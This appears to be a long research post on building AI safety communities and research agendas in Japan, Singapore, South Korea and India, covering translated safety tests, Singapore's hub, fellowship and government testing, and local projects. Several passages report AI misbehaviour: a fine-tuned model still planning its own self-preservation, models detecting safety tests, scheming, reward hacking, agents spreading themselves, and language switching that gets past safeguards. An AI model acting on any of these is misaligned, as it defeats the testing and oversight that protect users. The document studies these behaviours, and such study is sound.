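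Government testers have done more careful work in one Indian language, Telugu. For Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, experts from several countries translated or checked questions from three safety tests in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Telugu. The paper lists subjective translation as one of the project's limitations. Subjectivity matters more when translating a test than an essay. If a request for help with a crime sounds milder in Telugu than in English, a model may answer it only because of the milder wording, and the testers could wrongly conclude that its safeguards are weak in Telugu.

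### What machine translation leaves to people

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to translation. *translating everything with llms* describes using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to translate a long essay on AI risk into 17 languages for about $45, or less than $3 each. The languages included Japanese and Korean, but no Indian language. The model first wrote a summary and a glossary, then translated one chapter at a time using both as references.

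Friends of the author who read the Polish, French and Greek versions found them mostly accurate but awkward. Nobody reported on the Japanese or Korean. Several translations stopped mid-chapter because they reached a length limit. Korean was at particular risk, since its first chapter needed 2,352 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 1,051 in English. Raising the limit solves this, but an organiser who can't read Korean might not notice that the end of a chapter is missing.

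Newer models write much better, so the complaints about style are probably out of date, but other problems don't depend on style. The essay defines AGI by three English words that begin with A, G and I, so a translator has to choose between keeping the meaning and keeping the letters. In Polish, the model used a word for "alignment" that suggests levelling a surface. Polish effective altruists had already debated the question and settled on another word, which the model included in its glossary but never used in the text.

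Machine translation also makes conversation easier. In the 2023 discussion about Japan, an English speaker used ChatGPT to reply to a Japanese participant, who later answered using DeepL and Claude. Japanese volunteers once spent evenings translating articles, some of which software can now translate in seconds. They could do more good by choosing what people should read, finding Japanese examples and leading the discussion afterwards.

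A few bilingual researchers could draft a Korean glossary in a weekend, with a sentence on what each translated term leaves out. Human and machine translators could then use it in every later translation. It would probably take longer to get the Software Policy & Research Institute and the government's safety institute to agree on a Korean term for "loss of control".

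## Singapore's hub and the movement of Western institutions

A good glossary helps a student in Osaka read alignment research at home, but she still needs a supervisor and an employer, and most people who want both go to Berkeley or London. The alternative is to bring mentors, offices and fellowships to Asia, and Singapore has gone furthest with this. It now has a shared office, a residential fellowship and a branch of FAR.AI, the Berkeley research organisation. An international safety conference grew in Tokyo but then moved to Oxford.

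### A shared office for people with employers abroad

For its launch party, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) described itself as a space for co-working, events and community. The event page shows 112 attendees. Five members gave short talks. James Chua worked for Truthful AI, which tries to develop AI that doesn't lie. Siao Si Looi worked for FAR.AI, and Clement Neo worked for Apart Research, which runs hackathons and incubates research projects. Robin Staes-Polet came from The Future Society, a policy institute, and Nicholas Chen of PlethorAI spoke about the security of AI agents.

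At least four of these five organisations began in the West, so their staff could keep a Western employer while living in Singapore and working alongside others in the field. That is a real alternative to emigrating, but mainly for people who already have a job and a manager who allows remote work. At evening events, beginners could also meet people who earned a salary from AI safety, which is much harder in Tokyo, where almost everyone is a volunteer.

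By September 2025 the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) was looking for its first executive director. The director would set up a residency for leading researchers, bring existing training programmes to Singapore, make the hub a trusted adviser to governments, and manage the office and its paperwork, according to the job advertisement, *Executive Director*. SASH offered S$120,000 to S$150,000 a year (US$92,000 to US$115,000 at about S$1.30 to the US dollar), or roughly 30% of its 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That is also more than twice the average salary of a mid-career researcher in Japan. Singapore is an expensive place to build a hub, so building one there has to be justified on grounds other than cost.

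According to Scam.SG, a site that compiles public company records, SASH registered on 29 December 2025 as a company limited by guarantee, a form that many nonprofits use. Until then it probably needed another organisation to hold its money, which would explain why the 2025 grant was to go to Impact Academy. It may now be able to accept grants itself. Scam.SG lists four officers, who are not necessarily employees, and SASH does not appear to have published a staff count.

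Most of the plans in the advertisement have since made some progress. ML4Good's course came to Singapore the same month, and TARA probably followed in 2026. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a Tokyo engineer, describes SASH's growth from a local hub into one that recruits experts internationally. SASH showed a prototype for verifying AI systems at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China, and incubated Neo Research, which audited the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neo's tests of Chinese models also received international coverage, including The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

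The engineer admires SASH and uses it to criticise Japan, so this is a favourable account. But the shared office produced a working evaluation group within about two years, so it has contributed more than workspace.

### The first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship

In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) launched a programme for emerging researchers, whereas the residency in the advertisement was for established experts, who would find collaborators in Singapore. The programme ran from 21 September to 4 December, and fellows had to move to Singapore and work full time. SASH offered them S$5,000 a month, housing, travel, up to US$30,000 of computing per project, weekly advice from a mentor and support from a research manager. Projects could cover technical safety, loss of control or the governance of AI agents, and could end in a paper, policy brief or blog post.

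Much of this resembles MATS, and HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, names MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, as an adviser. The pay is lower, at S$5,000 a month. Three full months come to about US$11,500, or 60% of the $19,200 that MATS will pay for 12 weeks in winter 2027. Fellows do joint research and share a computing budget, so two people on a project would have up to $15,000 each, compared with roughly $18,000 for a MATS fellow in autumn 2026.

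The choice of mentors is more original. They came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the National University of Singapore (NUS), Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, FAR.AI, the company Lucid Computing, the International AI Safety Report and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. SASH wanted fellows to form working relationships between East and West that would outlast the programme.

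Singapore is a sensible place to try this. American and Chinese AI companies both have offices there. Fortune (2026) quotes a businessman, Gargeshwari, who says that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government. For these researchers, a short trip to Singapore may not be easy, but it is probably easier to explain than three months in Berkeley.

SASH promised that its fellows, but not its mentors, would be in Singapore. A professor in Oxford or Beijing could give an hour's advice each week by video, in which case fellows would have relied on each other, the research managers and others in the office for daily help. Mentors from NUS, and any from FAR.AI who live in Singapore, could have met fellows in person. For a beginner who needs help with her code at short notice, having a mentor nearby matters more than how many famous universities the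 mentors come from.

SASH does not appear to have published how many fellows it accepted, where they came from or what they produced. The fellowship has only just ended, so it is too early to expect finished papers or effects on the fellows' careers. But SASH could already have published the number and origins of the fellows, which it has known since September at the latest.

As a rough estimate, ten fellows working in pairs would cost SASH about $115,000 in stipends and another $150,000 for five full computing budgets. The total of $265,000 is almost four-fifths of the hub's 2025 grant, before flights, rent and research managers. Either the cohort was smaller than ten, or projects used much less than their full computing budgets, or SASH had other donors.

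### FAR.AI's first office outside the United States

FAR.AI opened its Singapore office on 30 July 2026. It calls the office its Asia Center of Excellence and plans to use it for research collaborations, events and partnerships across the Asia-Pacific region, according to its press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*. Edward Yee, FAR.AI's chief growth officer, stressed the relationships it had already built with two government agencies and NUS.

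FAR.AI is testing how persuasive chatbots are for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wants to know how they might affect vulnerable users. It worked with the Cyber Security Agency on a discussion paper about securing AI agents, presented in 2025. It also collaborates with Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor at NUS's AI institute. FAR.AI could have done most of this work from Berkeley with a few flights a year, and it did some of it before it had a Singapore office. A permanent office makes it easier to hire people who live in Singapore.

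It is unclear whether FAR.AI has hired any. It has not said how many people work in the office, how many of them are Singaporean or how many moved from California. It already had at least one person in the city, Looi, who spoke at SASH's launch. The office will change little in practice if it employs three people who used to work remotely from SASH, but if it employs ten researchers and trains local graduates, it could become the employer that Singapore's newcomers have lacked.

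The Tokyo engineer notes that FAR.AI arrived in the month Singapore published its second list of global research priorities, and calls this a major win "causal or not". The list is unlikely to have caused the move. FAR.AI had already held the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, and few organisations find premises and negotiate with two agencies in four weeks. Long acquaintance with officials is a better explanation. Events alone don't seem to be enough to bring an office, since FAR.AI also held its workshop in Seoul that July and did not open one there.

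FAR.AI is still run from Berkeley, and its directors could close the Singapore office if a large grant ended. People in Singapore would have little say. But local employees who lost their jobs would keep their experience and could take it to a university or to Neo Research. Tokyo's volunteers have gained less than this from most of their foreign visitors.

### The conference that moved from Tokyo to Oxford

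The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) started as an attempt to bring Western researchers to Japan. AI Safety Tokyo organised it with Noeon Research, a Tokyo-headquartered start-up of about 30 people that is trying to build interpretable general AI.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Odaiba, Tokyo | Tokyo Midtown | Examination Schools, Oxford |
| Length | Two days | One afternoon | One day |
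| Main organisers | AI Safety Tokyo, Noeon Research | AI Safety Tokyo, Noeon Research | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Noeon Research |
| Size | 105 attended | 120 seats | 300 places |

The first conference had 18 talks, including some by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The organisers wanted to show Japanese newcomers how people do technical safety research, and to create an event that specialists everywhere would expect each other to attend. They report in *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* that 45% of attendees met a new research collaborator. They thought they had achieved the first aim but were undecided about the second.

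The organisers had more trouble reaching Japanese people. Most attendees lived in Japan, but only 20%, or about 21 of the 105, were native Japanese speakers. The organisers had translated the website and press releases and written directly to universities, but they could not afford simultaneous interpretation. They suspected that many Japanese speakers stayed away because the event was in English. The conference did more for Tokyo's foreign residents than for Japanese researchers, so Japanese researchers lost less when it left than the attendance figure suggests.

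The 2025 conference was much shorter. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, the event page, lists two workshops, one by Ryota Kanai on consciousness and brain interfaces and one by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI on securing advanced AI. It also lists 169 attendees, but that is probably the number who signed up, since there were only 120 seats. Low demand therefore does not seem to be why the conference was shorter.

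Koskinen thinks the move to Oxford "cuts both ways": a conference that started in Tokyo was good enough for Noeon to pitch it to an Oxford institute, but Tokyo didn't have the funded organisations to keep it. AI Safety Tokyo had hoped in 2025 to run another conference if it found sponsors and collaborators, which supports the second point. The Oxford organisers present the event as the next in the series and hope to welcome back everyone who came in 2024 and 2025. Their page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, names MATS as a sponsor but gives no reason for the change of city.

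Money may be only part of the explanation. Rogers, AI Safety Tokyo's founder, co-hosted the 2025 event, but he already lived in Britain by then, and he moderated a panel for Noeon in Oxford. The conference may simply have followed one of its organisers. Koskinen's point still holds, because a paid organiser in Tokyo could have kept the conference there, but that may have required only one salary rather than funding for a whole ecosystem.

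Oxford was also more convenient for the specialists. After the 2024 conference, one attendee said the main obstacle to returning was jet lag. At least six of the eight confirmed speakers in 2026 worked for organisations based in Britain, and none worked for a Japanese one. The move probably helped with the original aim of creating a conference that specialists expect to attend, but it did nothing for the other aim of introducing newcomers in Japan to the research.

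People in Tokyo could still watch online, but the programme ran from 6 p.m. until after 2 a.m. in Japan, and the organisers didn't broadcast Victoria Krakovna's talk on testing whether models scheme. Online viewing was already a poor substitute in 2024, when about 400 people opened the stream but no more than 18 watched at once.

In 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the conference that Tokyo had lost and provided mentors for the fellowship in Singapore. Western institutions are evidently willing to work in Asia when somebody there has an office, staff and money to receive them. Koskinen mentions that volunteers are working on a physical hub in Tokyo, which would be a first step toward meeting those conditions.

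### What Singapore's government adds

Singapore's government is trying to get banks, hospitals and others to trust independent safety testers' results by accrediting the testers. Private donors can pay testers' salaries but can't secure that trust. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes the scheme, announced in May 2026, as the first of its kind in Asia. If companies start to choose accredited testers, they will pay for a kind of safety work that now depends largely on grants, and graduates of local courses will have employers who don't rely on annual funding from a foundation in California. The scheme is too new to know whether this will happen.

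Officials can also use research directly. IMDA can turn FAR.AI's chatbot tests into guidance for companies, while a volunteer group in Tokyo has no such direct route to a ministry. SASH has had contact with IMDA for some time. SASH supported Concordia AI's event *AI Governance in Singapore*, where an IMDA deputy director joined the panel. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Singapore's digital development minister said that the United Nations Development Programme was working with SASH and IMDA to connect the meeting's discussions with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. A philanthropic grant could not have given SASH, a young nonprofit, this connection to the UN.

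The state can also wait longer for results. Public money pays for the Digital Trust Centre and helped bring Tan Zhi Xuan back from Massachusetts to teach. A scholarship that takes a decade to produce a professor would make little sense for a donor who expects dangerous AI within five years, but it gave Singapore a supervisor who can train others.

Singapore's reasons for supporting safety are largely economic. Teo said the country could not outspend the largest AI powers and would compete on trust instead, with safety as "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Most of her speech concerned fraud, cyberattacks, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. She briefly mentioned loss of control, including studies of AI agents that try to preserve and spread themselves. A hub that wants to stay close to the government will find it easier to work on fake videos than on whether companies should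 build superintelligence.

Still, economic motives haven't stopped Singapore's officials from finding practical ways to work with a small nonprofit and even with student organisers. Japan's ministries also want to attract AI investment, but they have given Japan's volunteers almost nothing.

### Singaporeans and visitors

The fellowship was designed for people from elsewhere. Its free housing and flights were worth little to somebody who already lived in Singapore, and its purpose was cooperation between regions. The conditions didn't exclude Singaporeans, and any who were accepted would have had the same access to mentors. But SASH could reasonably call the programme a success if every fellow went home in December to Beijing or Oxford and kept in touch, even if no more people worked on AI safety in Singapore as a result.

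AI Safety South Africa's fellowship in Cape Town is a useful comparison for Singapore. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, it accepted about one applicant in 100, and its ten fellows came from eight countries, so at most three were South African. Such competitive selection favours people with research experience, who are more common in countries that already have supervisors. A programme in Singapore that selects purely on research record will probably have a similarly small share of local fellows.

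Visitors can still help the people who live there. Fellows worked in SASH's office, where a student from NUS might ask one of them about an experiment over lunch. Three months is enough for a few such conversations but not for supervising a thesis, so the benefit depends on some visitors staying or another cohort arriving soon.

To stay in Singapore, fellows need an employer and permission to work. SASH's advertisement for an executive director offered no visa sponsorship, so even its top job was practical only for people who could already work there. FAR.AI might sponsor researchers, though it hasn't said so. Other companies also compete for them. Fortune reports that Chinese technology companies offer $150,000 to $273,000 a year for Singapore posts that require a doctorate in AI. Even the lower salary works out to more than three times what the fellowship pays per month, and many fellows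 with student loans or children would find such an offer hard to refuse.

For Singaporean beginners, the cheaper local programmes probably matter more than the fellowship. ML4Good's short course, TARA's Saturday sessions and a research module with Tan all let them start without competing against applicants worldwide. The fellowship could then be a later step for the best of them, if SASH reserved a few places or let local students assist on projects. Counting how many fellows lived in Singapore before they applied, and how many have a job there in mid-2027, would show whether it works this way.

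People in India and Japan would still have to leave home. Singapore is much closer to Bangalore than London is, and a fellow from Bangalore could visit her family for a weekend. But her new contacts and any job that followed would be in Singapore, so the result for Bangalore could be the same as if she had gone to Berkeley. SASH could avoid this by sending a research manager to Bangalore for three months so that the fellow could stay at home.

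## Whether local research agendas have formed

A city can have a shared office, a fellowship and visiting mentors while people elsewhere still decide what its researchers study. Five signs would suggest that a country has its own agenda: people who work there choose the questions, funding continues after the first grant, the researchers have local employers, they train the next cohort, and groups abroad use their results. No single sign is conclusive. A professor in Tokyo may study the same problem as a fellow in Berkeley because she thinks it is the most important, and a subject nobody else studies may just be unpromising.

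### Japan

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) has older local roots than most volunteer groups. By Takahashi's account, Japanese academics began meeting in 2015 to discuss AI and society. Takahashi advised the government on draft guidelines for AI research in 2017 and published scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018. Some of these people already had their own questions when the 2023 conference in Tokyo introduced them to Western alignment researchers.

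In mid-2024 ALIGN had two main research projects. One was on whether, and under what conditions, humans, current AI and superintelligence could settle into a stable arrangement. It used collective predictive coding, the Japanese roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi's theory of how a group of agents comes to share symbols.

The other project tried to detect when a transformer learns a structure in its training data. At each step of training, the researchers tracked the learning coefficient, which roughly measures how complex the model effectively is. A sudden change suggests that the model has started to solve its task in a different way. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Western alignment researchers, including Jesse Hoogland, a MATS mentor, had already taken up the theory. The theory thus spread from Japan to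 Western researchers, but it was the work of a university mathematician and did not come out of field-building.

ALIGN's members have also done more abstract work. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. The paper acknowledges advice from ALIGN's community and davidad, a researcher who works in Britain. RIKEN, where Takahashi works, provided part of the funding, so this research did not depend on a Western grant.

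The most distinctive idea in ALIGN's circle is symbiosis. Hiroshi Yamakawa, one of its directors, describes four stages in people's approach to AI: using it as a tool, controlling it, aligning it and living with it as a partner. In *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, Endo (2025) tried to turn the last stage into a training method. Endo works at a company and at Tokyo Gakugei University, and thanks Yamakawa for advice.

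In Endo's method, a language model writes moral dilemmas and answers them. It then reviews each answer against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development and writes a new answer from a higher stage. Endo fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the new answers, then trained it to prefer them to the old ones. Afterwards, the model's answers reached stage six, the highest, and it gave a cooperative reply even when a prompt told it to protect itself by any means.

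This is weak evidence that the model's goals changed. The training rewarded answers that sounded like stage six, and a language model graded them, although developmental psychologists checked the results. In the published example, the trained model still produced a plan to secure its own existence by making sure people saw it as "natural and indispensable". An alignment researcher might call that a more polite form of the self-preservation the method was meant to remove. Still, one researcher in Tokyo had developed another's idea into an experiment, which is how a local agenda would normally begin.

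ALIGN's directors have jobs at universities, RIKEN and companies, so their research can continue without grants, but ALIGN can't hire anyone to join them. Its influence has also grown more slowly than it hoped. In June 2024 Takahashi wanted alignment to become a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. In 2026 Koskinen wrote that Japanese politicians and the public had hardly heard of AI risks, especially existential ones.

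Shiba AI Lab is larger. Its themes include multi-agent coordination, interpretability and evolutionary ways of developing AI. Koskinen doesn't name the papers the lab has presented at conferences, so it is hard to tell who chose their subjects or paid for the computing. The unpaid researchers presumably have other employers, and the papers may list those employers instead of the lab.

Noeon Research, the company that helped run the Tokyo conferences, draws little from ARENA in its approach. It is building an AI system around a graph of explicitly typed concepts and relations, which people should be able to inspect and revise more easily than an ordinary neural network. The company chooses its own questions and pays salaries, so it meets two of the signs better than any Japanese volunteer group. But it is trying to build general AI, and its design is safer only if people can still understand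 the graph once it is large enough to be useful.

Takashi Ishida's small group at the University of Tokyo has interests much closer to those of MATS. *Join our group at UTokyo!* lists subjects including scalable oversight, auditing, and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Besides Ishida, the group has a postdoctoral researcher, two doctoral students, a master's student and a laboratory assistant. Its subjects are not particular to Japan, but it gives students in Tokyo a supervisor for several years, which no imported course has done.

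Most Japanese safety research probably takes place in state institutes. Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists at least ten projects at AIST, the communications institute NICT and the National Institute of Informatics. Their researchers are checking language models' answers against the web, building a dataset for safety tests and running a large experiment with human evaluators. In February 2026, NICT began joint research with the company SB Intuitions on making Japanese language models safer without reducing their performance in Japanese (NICT, 2026).

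These institutes would almost certainly have done such work even if BlueDot and TARA had never existed. Some of Japan's work has also been useful abroad. The international network of safety institutes used AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of test questions, in its second joint test, according to slides from Korea AISI.

### Singapore

Singapore's government has chosen to focus on testing AI products across languages and cultures, a subject that suits the country. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* gives the reasons. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, points out that a request to criticise the monarchy is normal in one society and offensive in another. Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore adds that users can get past a model's safeguards by switching languages within a prompt.

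Lam recommends first checking whether a model's answers are culturally acceptable in a language the testers know well, and only then testing it in other languages. Otherwise the testers couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from poor cultural judgement or poor command of the language. Kankanhalli considers the lack of data the main obstacle, because people who know each culture have to write the test questions, which takes a long time.

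IMDA built an open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, for such tests. One trial with Moonshot showed that a mathematics tutor was answering questions about science, a minor fault but one that a school buying the tutor would want to know about. The international network also ran Moonshot, alongside the British institute's software, in its first joint test, so the toolkit has already been used outside Singapore.

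The testing has also grown. In late 2024, over 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The 2026 challenge drew participants from 14 countries and tested for data leaks. Singapore AISI's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that applications behaved inconsistently and protected data inadequately in some languages.

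Public money pays for most of this, and Kankanhalli says IMDA ensures long-term funding for local safety research. Singapore therefore shows more of the signs of a local research agenda than the other three countries. But officials chose the subject partly because companies will pay for trustworthy products, and some of the problems studied, such as a mathematics tutor straying into physics, have little to do with loss of control.

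### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is broader than the country's own research. The first version came out of a conference in April 2025 and grouped technical safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) presents its subjects as ones that researchers broadly agree are valuable, and that others can use to plan and fund their work. Over 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

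The second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, society's ability to cope when AI fails or people misuse it, because prevention alone was not stopping incidents. It also called for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for hard-to-remove safeguards on freely downloadable models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

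Singapore had a limited part in writing the document. Three of the 14 steering committee members work there, five in China, four in the United States and two in Canada. None works in Japan, South Korea or India. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, though IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing. The lead writers started from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities, then revised the text after comments from participants.

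The contents also suggest that this is a global agenda that Singapore hosted. None of the seven policy areas in the summary is about languages or culture. Multilingual safety testing appears further down, as one of four continuing problems with benchmarks. Singapore could have given this subject more space if it had wanted to promote its own speciality.

The host still benefited from deciding whom to invite. The listed contributors included three people from the Singapore AI Safety Hub, Clement Neo of Neo Research, which the hub incubated, and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the hub. Japan's institute had one contributor and South Korea's had two. The hub, a small nonprofit, had more contributors than either government institute, though the list doesn't show how much each person changed the text.

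### South Korea

South Korea's most unusual safety work depends on an industrial competition. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff, according to The Korea Times (2025). The government eliminates teams in stages about six months apart. A representative of the country's safety institute told a FAR.AI panel that the institute tests every competing model for performance and safety at each stage, and that very few institutes run such tests on a fixed schedule.

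The published scores had no separate category for safety. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The four remaining teams differed most in their user scores. LG's model received some praise for its attention to trustworthiness, so the experts may have considered safety. But Motif, which had the best result of the teams on a leading international benchmark, lost its place mainly because users found its model disappointing.

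The institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026. Its two rounds of the competition involved five teams and then four, so national models account for at most about nine of the 42 if each team submitted one model per round. It had not tested any model before release, and South Korea had no legal procedure for a company to hand one over early, as Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports. The ministry described its published results for Kanana, a model from Kakao, as a rare example of a government releasing its evaluation of a commercial model. Kakao was not one of the five competing teams.

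Regular testing gives the institute's staff practice and lets them compare successive versions. But even Motif's model scored 47 on the international benchmark, compared with 63 for the best foreign model. New dangerous abilities will probably appear abroad first, in models that Korean officials see only after release. The testing schedule also may not last, since the next round will leave two teams and the ministry is considering funding a single large model.

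The institute has also produced ideas that other countries could use. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, argues in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that computing power alone is a poor basis for requiring safety tests, because a small, specialised model can cause serious harm. Kim would also consider what the model can do, how independently it acts, how many people use it, which tools it can use and how sensitive its field is. A small model with access to hospital records might have to be tested even if a larger chatbot did not.

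Kim's other example was a six-month study with Singapore of AI agents that handle sensitive data. Each country ran its own tests on 12 scenarios, and both found that an agent could complete its task perfectly and still leak information. A company that checks only whether the task was completed would miss the leak. Two Asian institutes designed the study themselves, without needing an imported course.

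Outside government, most of the visible work in South Korea comes from KAIST. KAIST's *Professor Changick Kim's Team Develops Key Technology to Make Personalized AI Safer* describes a method for keeping a model safe when users customise it with their own data. ICML chose the paper for a spotlight presentation, as it did for about 2.2% of submissions. In 2025, KAIST's centre for explainable AI ran a tutorial series on how models work, including mechanistic interpretability (KAIST, 2025). South Korea therefore has local researchers who can teach the subject, though it has no obvious volunteer group like AI Safety Tokyo.

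Few of them were prominent at FAR.AI's international workshop in Seoul, where only one of the 11 listed speakers, Kim, was from a Korean institution.

### India

India's volunteer groups have taught more than they have published. AI Safety India hoped that its course would eventually lead to research papers, but there seems to be no public list of them. Axiom Futures got closer to local research with its fellowship in Bangalore. Members of SAAR, the mostly online group for technical researchers, could easily have published papers under their universities' or employers' names.

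Other Indian work did not come from these courses. Before it announced the safety institute, the government's IndiaAI Mission was already funding university projects on bias, explainability and machine unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). Balaraman Ravindran's group at IIT Madras also has university support. These researchers have salaries and students, which the volunteer groups lack.

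The 2026 Singapore Consensus included an official from India's IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation in Goa. Neither represented a group that had grown out of an imported safety course. The people in India who choose their own questions mostly work on the effects of AI in India and on trustworthy AI in general. The course graduates are more interested in catastrophic risks and have fewer supervisors and less money. A lasting alignment agenda in India would probably need somebody from the universities to supervise some of these graduates.

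### Topics taught abroad and studied at home

In 2024 Ryan Kidd described MATS's summer programme to ALIGN. The mentors mentioned in his *AI Safety Fieldbuilding* are a useful comparison for Asian research, though MATS has changed since then and the Asian examples are only a small selection.

| Subject | Mentors or mentor teams at MATS | Examples from the four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 13 | ALIGN's learning-coefficient project, KAIST's tutorials |
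| Oversight and control | 8 | Ishida's group in Tokyo |
| Evaluations | 8 | Government tests in Singapore and South Korea |
| Governance | 4 | Kim's proposal for triggering safety tests |
| Value alignment | 3 | Endo's moral training |
| Cooperative AI | 2 | Tan Zhi Xuan's laboratory in Singapore |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | ALIGN's study group |
| No equivalent heading | 0 | ALIGN's work on symbiosis, Singapore's tests of cultural differences |

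A third of the MATS mentors worked on interpretability, and ARENA devotes a week to it. In Asia the best-funded work is on evaluations, because governments pay for it and companies need the results. ARENA has no week on languages or culture, so someone who wants to work for Singapore's institute would have to learn about them elsewhere.

Imported skills can still help with local questions. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) examines the internals of a small Japanese model to find where it goes wrong on tasks that depend on culture. Most earlier studies of such failures looked only at the model's answers. The model came from a university project in Tokyo and the company Sakana AI. The method resembles the exercises in ARENA's interpretability week, and a TARA graduate in Tokyo could do similar work using existing techniques.

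Western programmes have had the clearest effect where no institution was already doing the work. The Singapore AI Safety Hub grew with a Western grant and then incubated Neo Research, which might not exist otherwise. In Japan, the 2023 conference probably made ALIGN larger and better connected, but its members' ideas about symbiosis and singular learning theory didn't come from Western courses. The programmes deserve little credit for KAIST's papers, Singapore's product tests or the projects at Japan's national institutes, because the institutions behind them have their own staff and money.

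### What the programmes say they are for

The organisations' stated aims differ in how far they allow for a local research agenda. Kidd described MATS's goals as helping promising researchers progress faster, supporting mentors and growing the field, none of which depends on where people live. A programme can fully achieve such goals without adding any researchers to the country it recruits from, and the same is true of several aims that sound more local.

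| Organisation | Declared aim | A success that would add no local researcher |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Help researchers and mentors, and grow the field | An alumna from Chennai takes a job in London |
| TARA | Train people who can't move abroad | A Tokyo graduate wins a fellowship in London |
| ALIGN | Be a hub for people in Japan and abroad | Foreign speakers fill its events |
| South Korea's institute | Be a global hub representing the Asia-Pacific region | Korean companies sell more AI abroad |
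| IMDA | Make Singapore a model for testing AI across cultures | Other governments adopt Moonshot |

The Korean entry comes from *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, in which Korea AISI also promises to help Korean companies compete and expand abroad. Koskinen believes that Japan could become Asia's largest AI safety hub, and Singapore is arguably a hub already. These ambitions are compatible if a hub is a place for meetings and joint tests. If it is the place where the region's best researchers move, only one or two cities can succeed, and a researcher from Hyderabad would have to leave India for any of them.

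### Whether a country needs its own agenda

Casper and Mindermann give good reasons to treat safety research as a shared task. Misuse or failure in one country can harm people anywhere, and a serious accident could make the public distrust AI everywhere. Sharing some kinds of safety research also does little harm to the company or country that shares it. They compare this sharing to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange information about aviation safety.

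On this view, a researcher in Seoul should work on the most important problem she can help to solve, wherever it arose. Small communities could waste years looking for a national speciality instead of improving work already under way in London. The joint study by South Korea and Singapore partly supports this view, because tests in two countries with different laws led to the same conclusion.

The argument for local research is that researchers can share a method without being able to apply it everywhere. The international network's multilingual tests suffered from subjective scoring, unreliable automatic grading and imperfect translation. Somebody who knows the language has to decide whether an answer is dangerous, rude or harmless. Local knowledge matters even more in policy. The American proposal to give government testers up to 30 days with a new model would not help Korean officials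 until South Korea had a legal way to receive the model.

Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, raised a related worry at the Seoul workshop that governments were copying a few models of AI regulation too quickly, when nobody yet knew which would work. Countries that try different rules can learn from each other's mistakes. This supports independent policy research more than independent technical research.

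The case for local judgement is weakest for problems such as a model hiding its goals, and strongest for tests, laws and public institutions. But local work can also protect people far away. If mixing Tamil and English in a prompt defeats an American model's safeguards, anyone can use the trick once it is public. A few researchers in Chennai could look for such prompts with little computing power, and would be much more likely to recognise a dangerous answer than a team in Berkeley that doesn't speak Tamil.
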